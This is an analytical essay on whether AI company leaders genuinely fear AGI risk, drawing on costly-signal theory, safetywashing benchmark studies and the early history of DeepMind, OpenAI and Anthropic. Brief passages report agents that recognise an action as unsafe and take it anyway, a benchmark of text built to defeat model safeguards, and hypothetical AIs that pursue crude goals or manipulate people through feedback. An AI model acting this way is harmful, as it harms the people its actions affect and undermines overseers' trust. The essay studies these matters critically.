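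The power to overrule the Trust therefore seems to have moved from outside investors mainly to the founders and staff. At OpenAI the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some questions. It is hard to guess how they would use it against the Trust, because many own shares, but people who fear AGI are also more likely than most to work there. The founders have mixed incentives too. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. A founder who kept that pledge would still have about $4 billion tied to the share price, but could easily afford to lose some of it.

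### How much room leaders have

Companies under similar competitive pressure make different choices, so competition can't decide everything. Google and Meta, which both earn most of their revenue from advertising, split over the 2023 extinction statement, but that is weak evidence because signing required no sacrifice. A better comparison is between people who left OpenAI to start their own companies. Anthropic's founders created the Trust when, in Fried's words, they "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted". Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati also needed capital for their new companies, but neither set up a similar body with power over investors.

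Investors have also been less demanding than the argument assumes. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. In November, they bought about $81 billion worth in the public offering, although Anthropic had warned that ordinary shareholders generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. The shares closed above the offer price on November 20. Investors may be willing to fund a company that puts its mission first, or they may not expect the mission to cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

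The founders' control does make Anthropic's future decisions easier to interpret. A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss may honestly say that they left him no choice. Amodei can no longer say that about his shareholders, although he can still say that his rivals or the $900 billion left him no choice. Anthropic filed an S-1 that, on Mowshowitz's reading, ruled out slowing down on its own. Five weeks later it postponed a training run, so its leaders evidently have some freedom to choose.

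Even if a company is free to put its mission ahead of profit, doing so may not change much for the world. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to quickly take any profitable opportunity that a "guarded" firm gives up for its mission. Holding back would give safety researchers a lot of time if those firms were two years behind, but very little if they were two months behind.

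## How an outsider can test for real concern

When the leaders of an AI company have some freedom to choose, their choices are much stronger evidence of what they believe than their speeches are. A chief executive who fears extinction could give the same speech as one who only wants to look responsible.

### Why words settle little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and outsiders can't verify it. Cheap talk works well between friends arranging lunch, because both want to end up in the same restaurant. But a company and the public don't always want the same thing. Regulators, job applicants and customers may treat a company better if they think it is careful, so even a careless company has a reason to sound careful.

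Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "signal" to mean anything observable that people can use to judge a company, including what it doesn't say or do. She argues that a declaration of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent by itself, because such a signal must reliably accompany ethical behaviour. If careful and careless companies both publish a page of AI principles, readers can't use the page to tell which kind of company wrote it. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as a lie, since a company may send one unintentionally.

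A warning about AGI might hurt the company that issues it by scaring off a customer or encouraging a legislator to write a strict law. But the company can choose the wording, the audience and the date, which keeps the risk low. Reassurance carries just as little risk. Huang's remark that the worries are "made up" did Nvidia no harm, and a chip seller might say it whether or not he had studied the question.

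### What makes an act informative

LessWrong's entry *Signaling* quotes a definition by Yvain, a name that Scott Alexander used to write under. A signal is an action that is "more likely or less costly if the information is true". The part about cost can be written as two conditions. Let b be what a company gains when outsiders believe that it is concerned about AGI risk. Let c₁ be what the act costs a concerned company and c₂ what it costs an unconcerned one. The act separates the two if

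b − c₁ ≥ 0 and b − c₂ < 0.

An outsider can use an act to test for real concern if a concerned company would at least break even on it and an unconcerned one would lose. If both would get the same benefit, the act must cost the concerned company less (c₁ < c₂), so a high price is not enough to tell them apart. For example, if the act cost every company $1 billion, either all of them would gain from it or none would.

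The same act can be a smaller sacrifice for a concerned company because it gets something it wants in return. In an invented example, delaying a model by two months loses a company $500 million in sales but earns it a reputation for care worth $300 million. A concerned company that values the extra safety testing at $250 million comes out $50 million ahead, so it delays. An unconcerned company puts no value on the testing and would lose $200 million, so it releases the model on schedule. If the reputation were worth $600 million, both would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay which company was concerned.

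Technology can also make a signal less informative by making it easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses senders who can use AI to produce their signals. A signal stays informative only if it costs an imitator at least as much as they would gain from being believed. When AI lowers that cost, sincere senders and imitators may send the same signal, which economists call pooling. A long safety report used to require people who understood the subject, but a model can now draft much of it, so its length is weaker evidence of concern than it was.

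The benefit b can also differ between companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one, because trust gives it time to build an overwhelming advantage. It would therefore accept any fixed loss that the restrained state would accept. An AI company that only wants to get ahead might likewise gain at least as much from regulators' trust as a careful company would.

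Patell and Guest add two difficulties that also apply to companies. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to someone who later controls very powerful AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change, either because new people take over or because power changes the people already there. A sacrifice that a company made in 2026 is therefore evidence about the people running it at the time.

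### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a theory of costly signals to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it, and Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time. The paper's four kinds of signal come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the total depends on what the sender does next. The examples in this table follow CSET's.

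| Kind | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on what it does next? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing to account for how it uses the AI chips in its data centres |
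| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Research into models whose workings people can understand |

Tied hands work only if somebody will punish a broken promise, and the punishment has to be worse for the company than keeping the promise. A week of bad press may not be. Sunk costs don't depend on punishment because the company has already spent the money, but for the same reason they give it no incentive to behave well afterwards. A company can stop paying instalments, so they may need tied hands to support them, as Quek notes.

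Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are those a company can at least partly recover by keeping its commitment. A company that pays for research into understandable models can recover some of the money by building such models, for instance because engineers find their faults faster. If it drops the plan, it wastes the investment. Patell and Guest suggest a more direct version for governments, in which a state puts assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. A company could back a safety promise the same way.

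Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. The participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that sending the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, only the high cost made the threat more credible than no cost. With reducible costs, the low cost did too. The experiment measured what people find convincing, which is not necessarily what ought to convince them, and the participants were judging imaginary countries. But it suggests that companies get little credit for small gestures.

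Most real acts combine several kinds of costly signal. Building a testing facility is a sunk cost, staffing it is an instalment cost, and announcing it to the press ties the company's hands a little.

### How much an act should change one's mind

An outsider can learn more about a company's concern from a sacrifice than from a warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 companies are concerned about AGI risk and 100 are not, and that 90% of the concerned companies and 70% of the others warn about AGI. Of the 160 companies that warn, 90 are concerned, so hearing a warning raises the probability that a company is concerned from 50% to 56%. Suppose also that 50% of the concerned companies and 10% of the others make a real sacrifice for safety. Of the 60 companies that make one, 50 are concerned, so seeing a sacrifice raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

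Silence can be more informative than a warning. With the same numbers, 40 companies give no warning and only ten of them are concerned, so silence lowers the probability of concern to 25%. Making no sacrifice lowers it only to 36%, because half of the concerned companies don't make one either.

A sceptic and a believer can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree, because they start from different estimates. Someone who initially thinks 20% of companies are concerned should put the chance that a particular company is concerned at 24% after it issues a warning and at 56% after it makes a sacrifice.

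They may also disagree about the percentages, since nobody has a list of unconcerned companies to count. Anyone who agrees with Andrew Ng that warnings are good publicity might think that 90% of unconcerned companies would issue them too, in which case a warning is no evidence of concern. The strength of any act as evidence depends largely on how often an unconcerned company would do the same.

Real companies vary in how concerned they are. Suppose there are equal numbers of strongly concerned, mildly concerned and unconcerned companies, and that 50%, 30% and 10% of them make the sacrifice. An outsider who sees a company make it can be 89% sure that the company is at least mildly concerned, but only 56% sure that it is strongly concerned. When motives are mixed, it is often better to ask how much a company will give up. If it knowingly loses $500 million in sales for a reputation worth $300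 million, it must value whatever else it gets from the decision at $200 million or more. That other benefit could be safety or the goodwill of its own staff.

The arithmetic also goes wrong if people count the same evidence more than once. Ten independent warnings would raise the probability from 50% to about 93%, but if one chief executive gives the same speech in ten cities, the last nine speeches add almost no evidence. Sacrifices can overlap too, as when delaying a training run also delays a product launch. Companies also publicise the sacrifices they make, but not the ones they considered and rejected.

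Signals can also contradict each other, as CSET points out. OpenAI's detailed safety document for GPT-4 might have suggested caution, but it came out four months after the release of ChatGPT, which seemed to push the whole industry to hurry.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or policy as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce it. The word comes from posts on online AI safety forums and is modelled on "greenwashing". Jay Westerveld coined that term after hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also cut the hotels' laundry bills. An AI company might similarly choose to work on a safety problem that suits its business, or start a safety team and give it little power.

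In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this complaint measurable by examining whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) mostly reflect its general capability. Many of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, so the criticism comes from people who take AGI risk seriously.

The researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse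 on the safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG attacks | It resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
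| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a better ethics score and call it progress on safety, although it would have trained the bigger model anyway. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety result. BBQ's designers included that part as an ordinary question-answering check, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%, compared with an average of 67.5% between two capability benchmarks.

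Even when a safety score correlates highly with capability, a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But the same growth in capability also made models more sycophantic and more knowledgeable about weapons, so a company that reports only the ethics score leaves out what got worse. The omission may not be deliberate. Ren and colleagues blame some safetywashing on public relations, but also on researchers who want grants and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work.

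Later studies mostly support this worry, with some exceptions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or refuses too many harmless ones, measured something separate. The pattern was similar for older and newer models.

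A bias test can end up testing reasoning. In one question from the BBQ bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, and that it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

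Agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder still to score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the main measure, beating five of the 21 models tested. Three agent-safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could advertise whichever result it liked. The smallest Llama model in the group got the best safety score on a test that gives agents harmful tasks, because it completed the fewest of them. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

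*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several studies agents identified an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A good score on a written ethics test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave, and even weaker evidence of what its developer cares about.

### Five questions for any act

An outsider can put the same five questions to a promise, a donation, a delay or a test result.

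1. Did it cost something? The cost can be money, time, customers or power. Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons did have a price, since The Next Web reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. That is better evidence that Anthropic will pay for a principle than that it fears AGI.
2. Can outsiders check it? When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 partners, everyone else could see that they had no access. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers.
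3. Can the company reverse it? Anthropic loosened its own safety policy in February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Companies need some room to correct bad rules. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that the bar for changing them should be much higher, especially just before an event they would affect, and that a company should accept some real costs even from a rule it has come to think is dumb.
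4. Does it bind the company when rivals don't follow? A company with no interest in slowing down could safely offer to do so if everybody else did, as long as it expected at least one rival to refuse.
5. Would it have paid anyway? *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI. Bad advice or toxic output costs them customers or fines, so they invest in safety to raise their profits. Their supplier invests too, even though the model assumes that accidents don't cost it anything directly. Ordinary safety spending is therefore what we'd expect from a company that never thought about extinction, and only the spending beyond that is evidence of concern.

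The fifth question is the hardest to answer because it requires guessing what an indifferent company would have done. A rival that plays down the danger is a useful comparison. If the rival spends about as much on the same kind of testing, the testing probably pays for itself.

The test's main weakness is that a rich company can buy expensive signals. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives $100 million, or 0.01% of its value, to safety research. If a better reputation makes the company worth just 0.1% more, it gains $1 billion, ten times the gift, so an indifferent company would give the money too. The larger the company, the more it gains from looking careful for the same size of grant.

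An outsider can measure a company's sacrifice as a share of what the company has, and look for sacrifices of things that money can't easily replace, such as a few months' lead over a rival or the power to overrule the management. Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, so a worried start-up might make no sacrifice because it couldn't survive one. The absence of a sacrifice therefore counts for more against a company with $100 billion in the bank than against a start-up.

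Patell and Guest think several measures together may convince people when no single one would. An AI company could let outside evaluators publish their findings without its permission, give someone else a veto over new models, and put money in escrow that it would lose if it broke its own rules. A rich company might accept any one of these to improve its image, but accepting all three would be a lot of trouble just to appear concerned.

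## Early warnings and cultural endorsements

A warning about AGI is more believable from somebody with nothing to sell, so it matters when the heads of AI companies first gave theirs. Alexander says they gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. He is mostly right about the dates, but the early warnings often differed from today's, and some came from people who had already invested in AI.

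| Date | Who | Statement | Stake in AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Shane Legg | Discusses superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis | None |
| October 2013 | Dario Amodei | Debates the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky | None, as a biophysicist at Stanford |
| August and October 2014 | Elon Musk | AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons; building it is "summoning the demon" | Shares in the start-up Vicarious and, until January, DeepMind; ran Tesla |
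| Early 2015 | Sam Altman | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups |
| July 2017 | Dario Amodei | Fears an arms race between laboratories | A salary from OpenAI, then a nonprofit |

### DeepMind's founders

Legg defended his thesis on June 17, 2008, according to an announcement by his Swiss university (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). The thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly about how an ideal learning system would behave in an unfamiliar environment, then turns to what superintelligent machines would mean for the world. In 2010, Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI.

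Legg told TIME that he used to bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and how risky it might be, to see how people reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He thought it was important for people to be comfortable with such ideas. Even then, talking about AGI risk helped him find suitable colleagues, a benefit companies also get from it today.

By 2011, Legg was calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could make such a system safe before understanding how it would work. This is a difficulty for safety research, but it also gave him a reason to start building such a system.

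DeepMind's early investors disagreed about AGI. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, provided £1.4 million of its first £2 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, Thiel had said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about superintelligence taking too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had the opposite worry. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he put the probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI, in double digits this century. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists both men as owners of DeepMind, along with Musk. When Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return. Investors could profit from DeepMind whether they feared AGI or wanted it sooner.

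DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board as part of the sale, a request that could have lost them the buyer. But outsiders had no way to check what they got. The Guardian asked repeatedly who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. Hassabis eventually said in January 2016 that it had met and was "an internal board". The founders also reportedly got Google to rule out military uses of their technology. By 2026 Google had signed the Pentagon deal over which Alex Turner resigned.

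### Amodei as a sceptic

Amodei's first recorded discussion of the danger was on October 27, 2013, at a meeting with Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) lists the participants as Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. Alexander cites the meeting as proof of Amodei's early concern, but in the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei spends much of his time arguing that Yudkowsky is too worried.

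Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy and can do so only by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiley faces instead. Amodei found this implausible. He said the system would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to get them to smile at all, so it would be strange for programmers to give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers wouldn't know its goal, only that it had produced happiness the last 10,000 times.

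Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make a basic mistake about how the world works, and so never become a threat. Safety and competence might therefore go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said an AI could work without being safe. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei also thought it shouldn't be too hard to look inside a question-answering AI, and that people rally fairly easily behind safety problems. For example, he pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously.

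He did see some danger in a system that included people's reactions to its answers in its own plans, because it could then manipulate them. He proposed keeping such a system's memory small and limiting how many rounds of feedback it could go through before its designers changed it significantly.

The transcript is good evidence that Amodei cared about the subject when it could not help his career in biophysics, but it doesn't show that he was already giving the warning he gave in 2026. He estimated a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe after he had joined the industry. Andrew Ng's theory that people become more alarmist as they get attention for it fits Amodei better than it fits Altman. So does the less cynical explanation that Amodei watched the systems improve and changed his mind.

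By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he described a safety team of two, himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join. He feared that more organisations would join the race once they saw how powerful AI was, and hoped that somebody could make them cooperate. OpenAI paid him a salary but, as a nonprofit, had no shares to give him. His paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the episode notes also describe, set out five ways in which a learning system could behave dangerously without its designers intending it.

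In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the blogger jefftk reported that Amodei thought the most valuable safety work also helped solve current problems. If Amodei was right, a laboratory unconcerned about extinction would also have wanted to fund much of that work.

### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

Musk had a more complicated stake. He met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel organised, according to The News International's *What did Demis Hassabis say about flawed Mars plan*, and invested in DeepMind. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return. The sums were small relative to his wealth, which supports this claim, though it was also a convenient one for an investor to make. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, compared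 developing it to summoning a demon, and said there should be some regulatory oversight. Tesla was introducing its first driver-assistance system that month, so the warnings were poor advertising for its cars.

Altman set out his fears in two blog posts in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he argued that a superhuman system might wipe people out without hating them, simply by pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any ill. He thought the danger was probably far off, but its timing was hard to predict because progress might look slow and then speed up suddenly.

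In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on every government to regulate AI development. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of an AI's self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of their code. The first superhuman AI would have to avoid harming humanity, watch for rival systems and have no other effect on the world, although he admitted that nobody knew how to build that. He also dismissed the worry that a little regulation would hand the lead to another country.

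Altman had no AI laboratory when he wrote this, and most of the proposals would have burdened anyone who did. But he also wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", with plenty of funding for groups that complied. Less than three months later he was planning such a group. In June 2015 he told a conference that AI would probably bring about "the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" before then. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) adds that he would have spent perhaps $100 billion on safety research if he had been president. Altman was at least partly joking, but he evidently saw no need to choose between fearing AI and investing in it.

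Concern about AI was also becoming fashionable, and even people with nothing to sell could enjoy being thought far-sighted for voicing it. VentureBeat noted that Altman's call for regulation followed similar comments by Musk and Bill Gates. The trade site Dataconomy headlined its story *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

The early warnings weren't independent either. Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his posts, "especially Dario", and three of the seven (Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser) had been at the 2013 meeting. Several of the warnings came from a small circle of people who knew each other and had read the same book. Counting each warning as a separate discovery of the danger would exaggerate the evidence, although the friendships show that the circle was discussing AI risk before there was a company to promote.

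### Why they founded OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while its staff got "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Musk's lawsuit later made the email public. Written before OpenAI had a name, it combines the argument that somebody will build AI anyway with fear of Google and the wish to recruit. In June, Altman proposed making safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

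OpenAI's founders presented openness as the safeguard when they announced the organization in December. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as saying that AI should be available to everyone and "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Musk said "we want AI to be widespread" in an interview that the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* reproduces. They reasoned that if many people had powerful AI, no one person could use it to dominate the rest.

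Alexander, who now defends the sincerity of AI leaders, attacked this plan within days. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, he imagined an inventor who finds a way to build a nuclear bomb as cheaply as a Model T. The bomb destroys half the world if its builder makes a mistake. To keep any one country from monopolising it, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. Openness helps against a tyrant, but it makes things worse if the main danger is an accident.

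A correspondent whose name OpenAI later blacked out sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Three weeks before this private exchange, they had told the public that openness was a safeguard.

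Musk's fear of Google seems to have been real. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. But in 2017, after agreeing that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, the founders fell out over who would control a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever wrote to him that September, also on behalf of Greg Brockman, that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

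### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge after he had put in $38 million. By then he had his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked for $150 billion in damages and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The money would have gone to a charitable trust, not to Musk, which fits his claim to be defending a principle. But winning would also have crippled a competitor. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival, which Musk denied.

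After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on May 18, 2026, and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026; Fox Business, *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises also failed.

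The verdict does not settle either side's motives. Musk sued too late, so the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him in order to enrich themselves (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). Musk's side said that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers spoke of "sour grapes" (Semafor).

The documents are more useful than the verdict. They include Brockman's private journal, where he asked during the 2017 negotiations, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" People rarely keep private journals to impress regulators, so this is better evidence of motive than any speech. It shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but not that wealth was his only concern. The same journal records his unease about how the founders were treating Musk.

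The evidence reflects no better on Musk. SFist (2026) reported that he was keen for the jury to hear that AI might kill everyone. The court also saw friendly texts between him and Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI, their common competitor. In 2014, Zuckerberg had asked Musk to stop frightening people about AI. OpenAI kept its $852 billion valuation and its plans for a share listing, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) judged that the case had harmed both sides.

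### The New Yorker's account

Three weeks before the trial, the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people, read unpublished internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), memos that Sutskever, Amodei and others compiled amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), Klonick, Farrow and Marantz discussed how Altman sells his products to regulators and world leaders as well as investors.

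Most of this concerns whether Altman is honest, which is separate from whether he fears AGI. A passage that Alexander quotes is more relevant. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

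Alexander writes that this and similar incidents divided OpenAI into a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, which usually won. The witnesses have reasons to remember Altman and Brockman unkindly, since Hedley worked for Amodei, and Amodei and Sutskever both went on to found competing companies. But Hedley's story matches Brockman's own journal. Brockman's questions were also reasonable for a laboratory that could not otherwise afford to compete with Google, which is how concern for the mission and concern for money led to the same decisions.

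### What an early date can prove

Legg wrote his thesis before DeepMind existed, and Altman wrote his blog posts before ChatGPT existed, so neither could have been promoting them. The early dates rule out the theory that a marketing department invented the danger. They don't show how much the belief still matters to the people who held it, since someone can keep repeating a conviction long after it has stopped affecting any decision.

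The five people at the 2013 meeting all took AGI risk seriously, but their views already differed and they went on to do different things. Amodei founded a company that builds frontier models, and Karnofsky later joined it. Muehlhauser went into grantmaking, Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and Yudkowsky campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Nobody could have predicted from their shared concern alone which of them would run an AI company.

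The sample is also biased, because people whose fear of AI in 2013 kept them away from it don't run AI companies now. Today's chief executives had fears compatible with building it, so their long history of concern is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Praise for *Superintelligence*

Musk, Gates and Altman all recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* within a year of its publication in 2014. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. Gates said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned, and in March he told a conference in China that he highly recommended the book. According to Brundage's (2015) summary, the book describes several ways superintelligence might come about, argues that the result would probably be catastrophic by default, and examines strategies for avoiding this.

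These recommendations helped spread the book's ideas widely. In 2015 MIRI and Bostrom's own institute at Oxford each had a budget of only about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Neither could have paid for the attention that Musk attracted with one tweet. Famous admirers also made the subject less risky for researchers' reputations, because anyone who worried about seeming "bonkers" for studying AI risk could now point out that Gates was worried about it too.

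The endorser also benefits, because praising the right book shows people who care about its subject that the endorser is one of them. In 2015, those people included some of the researchers a new laboratory would want to hire. The book was already associated with a particular group before it was published. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser mentioned that he was starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft and inviting people from MIRI's technical workshops.

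A billionaire could recommend *Superintelligence* with almost no sacrifice. Bostrom did not ask readers to close a business or give up a product, and they could even conclude that the best response was to found an AI company. Musk also gave $10 million to safety research, which was a larger commitment than a tweet. The risk of endorsing an idea also depends on timing. Legg risked some ridicule by discussing superintelligence in 2008, but by the time Altman did so in March 2015, the subject had become fashionable.

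### Effective altruism and Yudkowsky

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members came to see AI as one of the world's most important problems. MIRI described Amodei in 2014 as a member of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading figures, married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. The next year another prominent effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, invested about $500 million in Anthropic through his cryptocurrency business. Belonging to this community was very useful to a young company that needed money and staff.

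Effective altruism then became an embarrassment. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In 2023 Altman called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Leaders can drop a label and keep the beliefs behind it, so we can infer little from this about whether Anthropic still worries about AI. But it does suggest that public membership of a movement is weak evidence of concern, since people claim it or play it down depending on whether it helps them.

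In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. This was an odd compliment, and perhaps a tease, because Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning people about AGI. It was also partly true, since Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise the conference where DeepMind's founders approached Thiel. Warning people about a technology can make them want to build it, whatever the intent.

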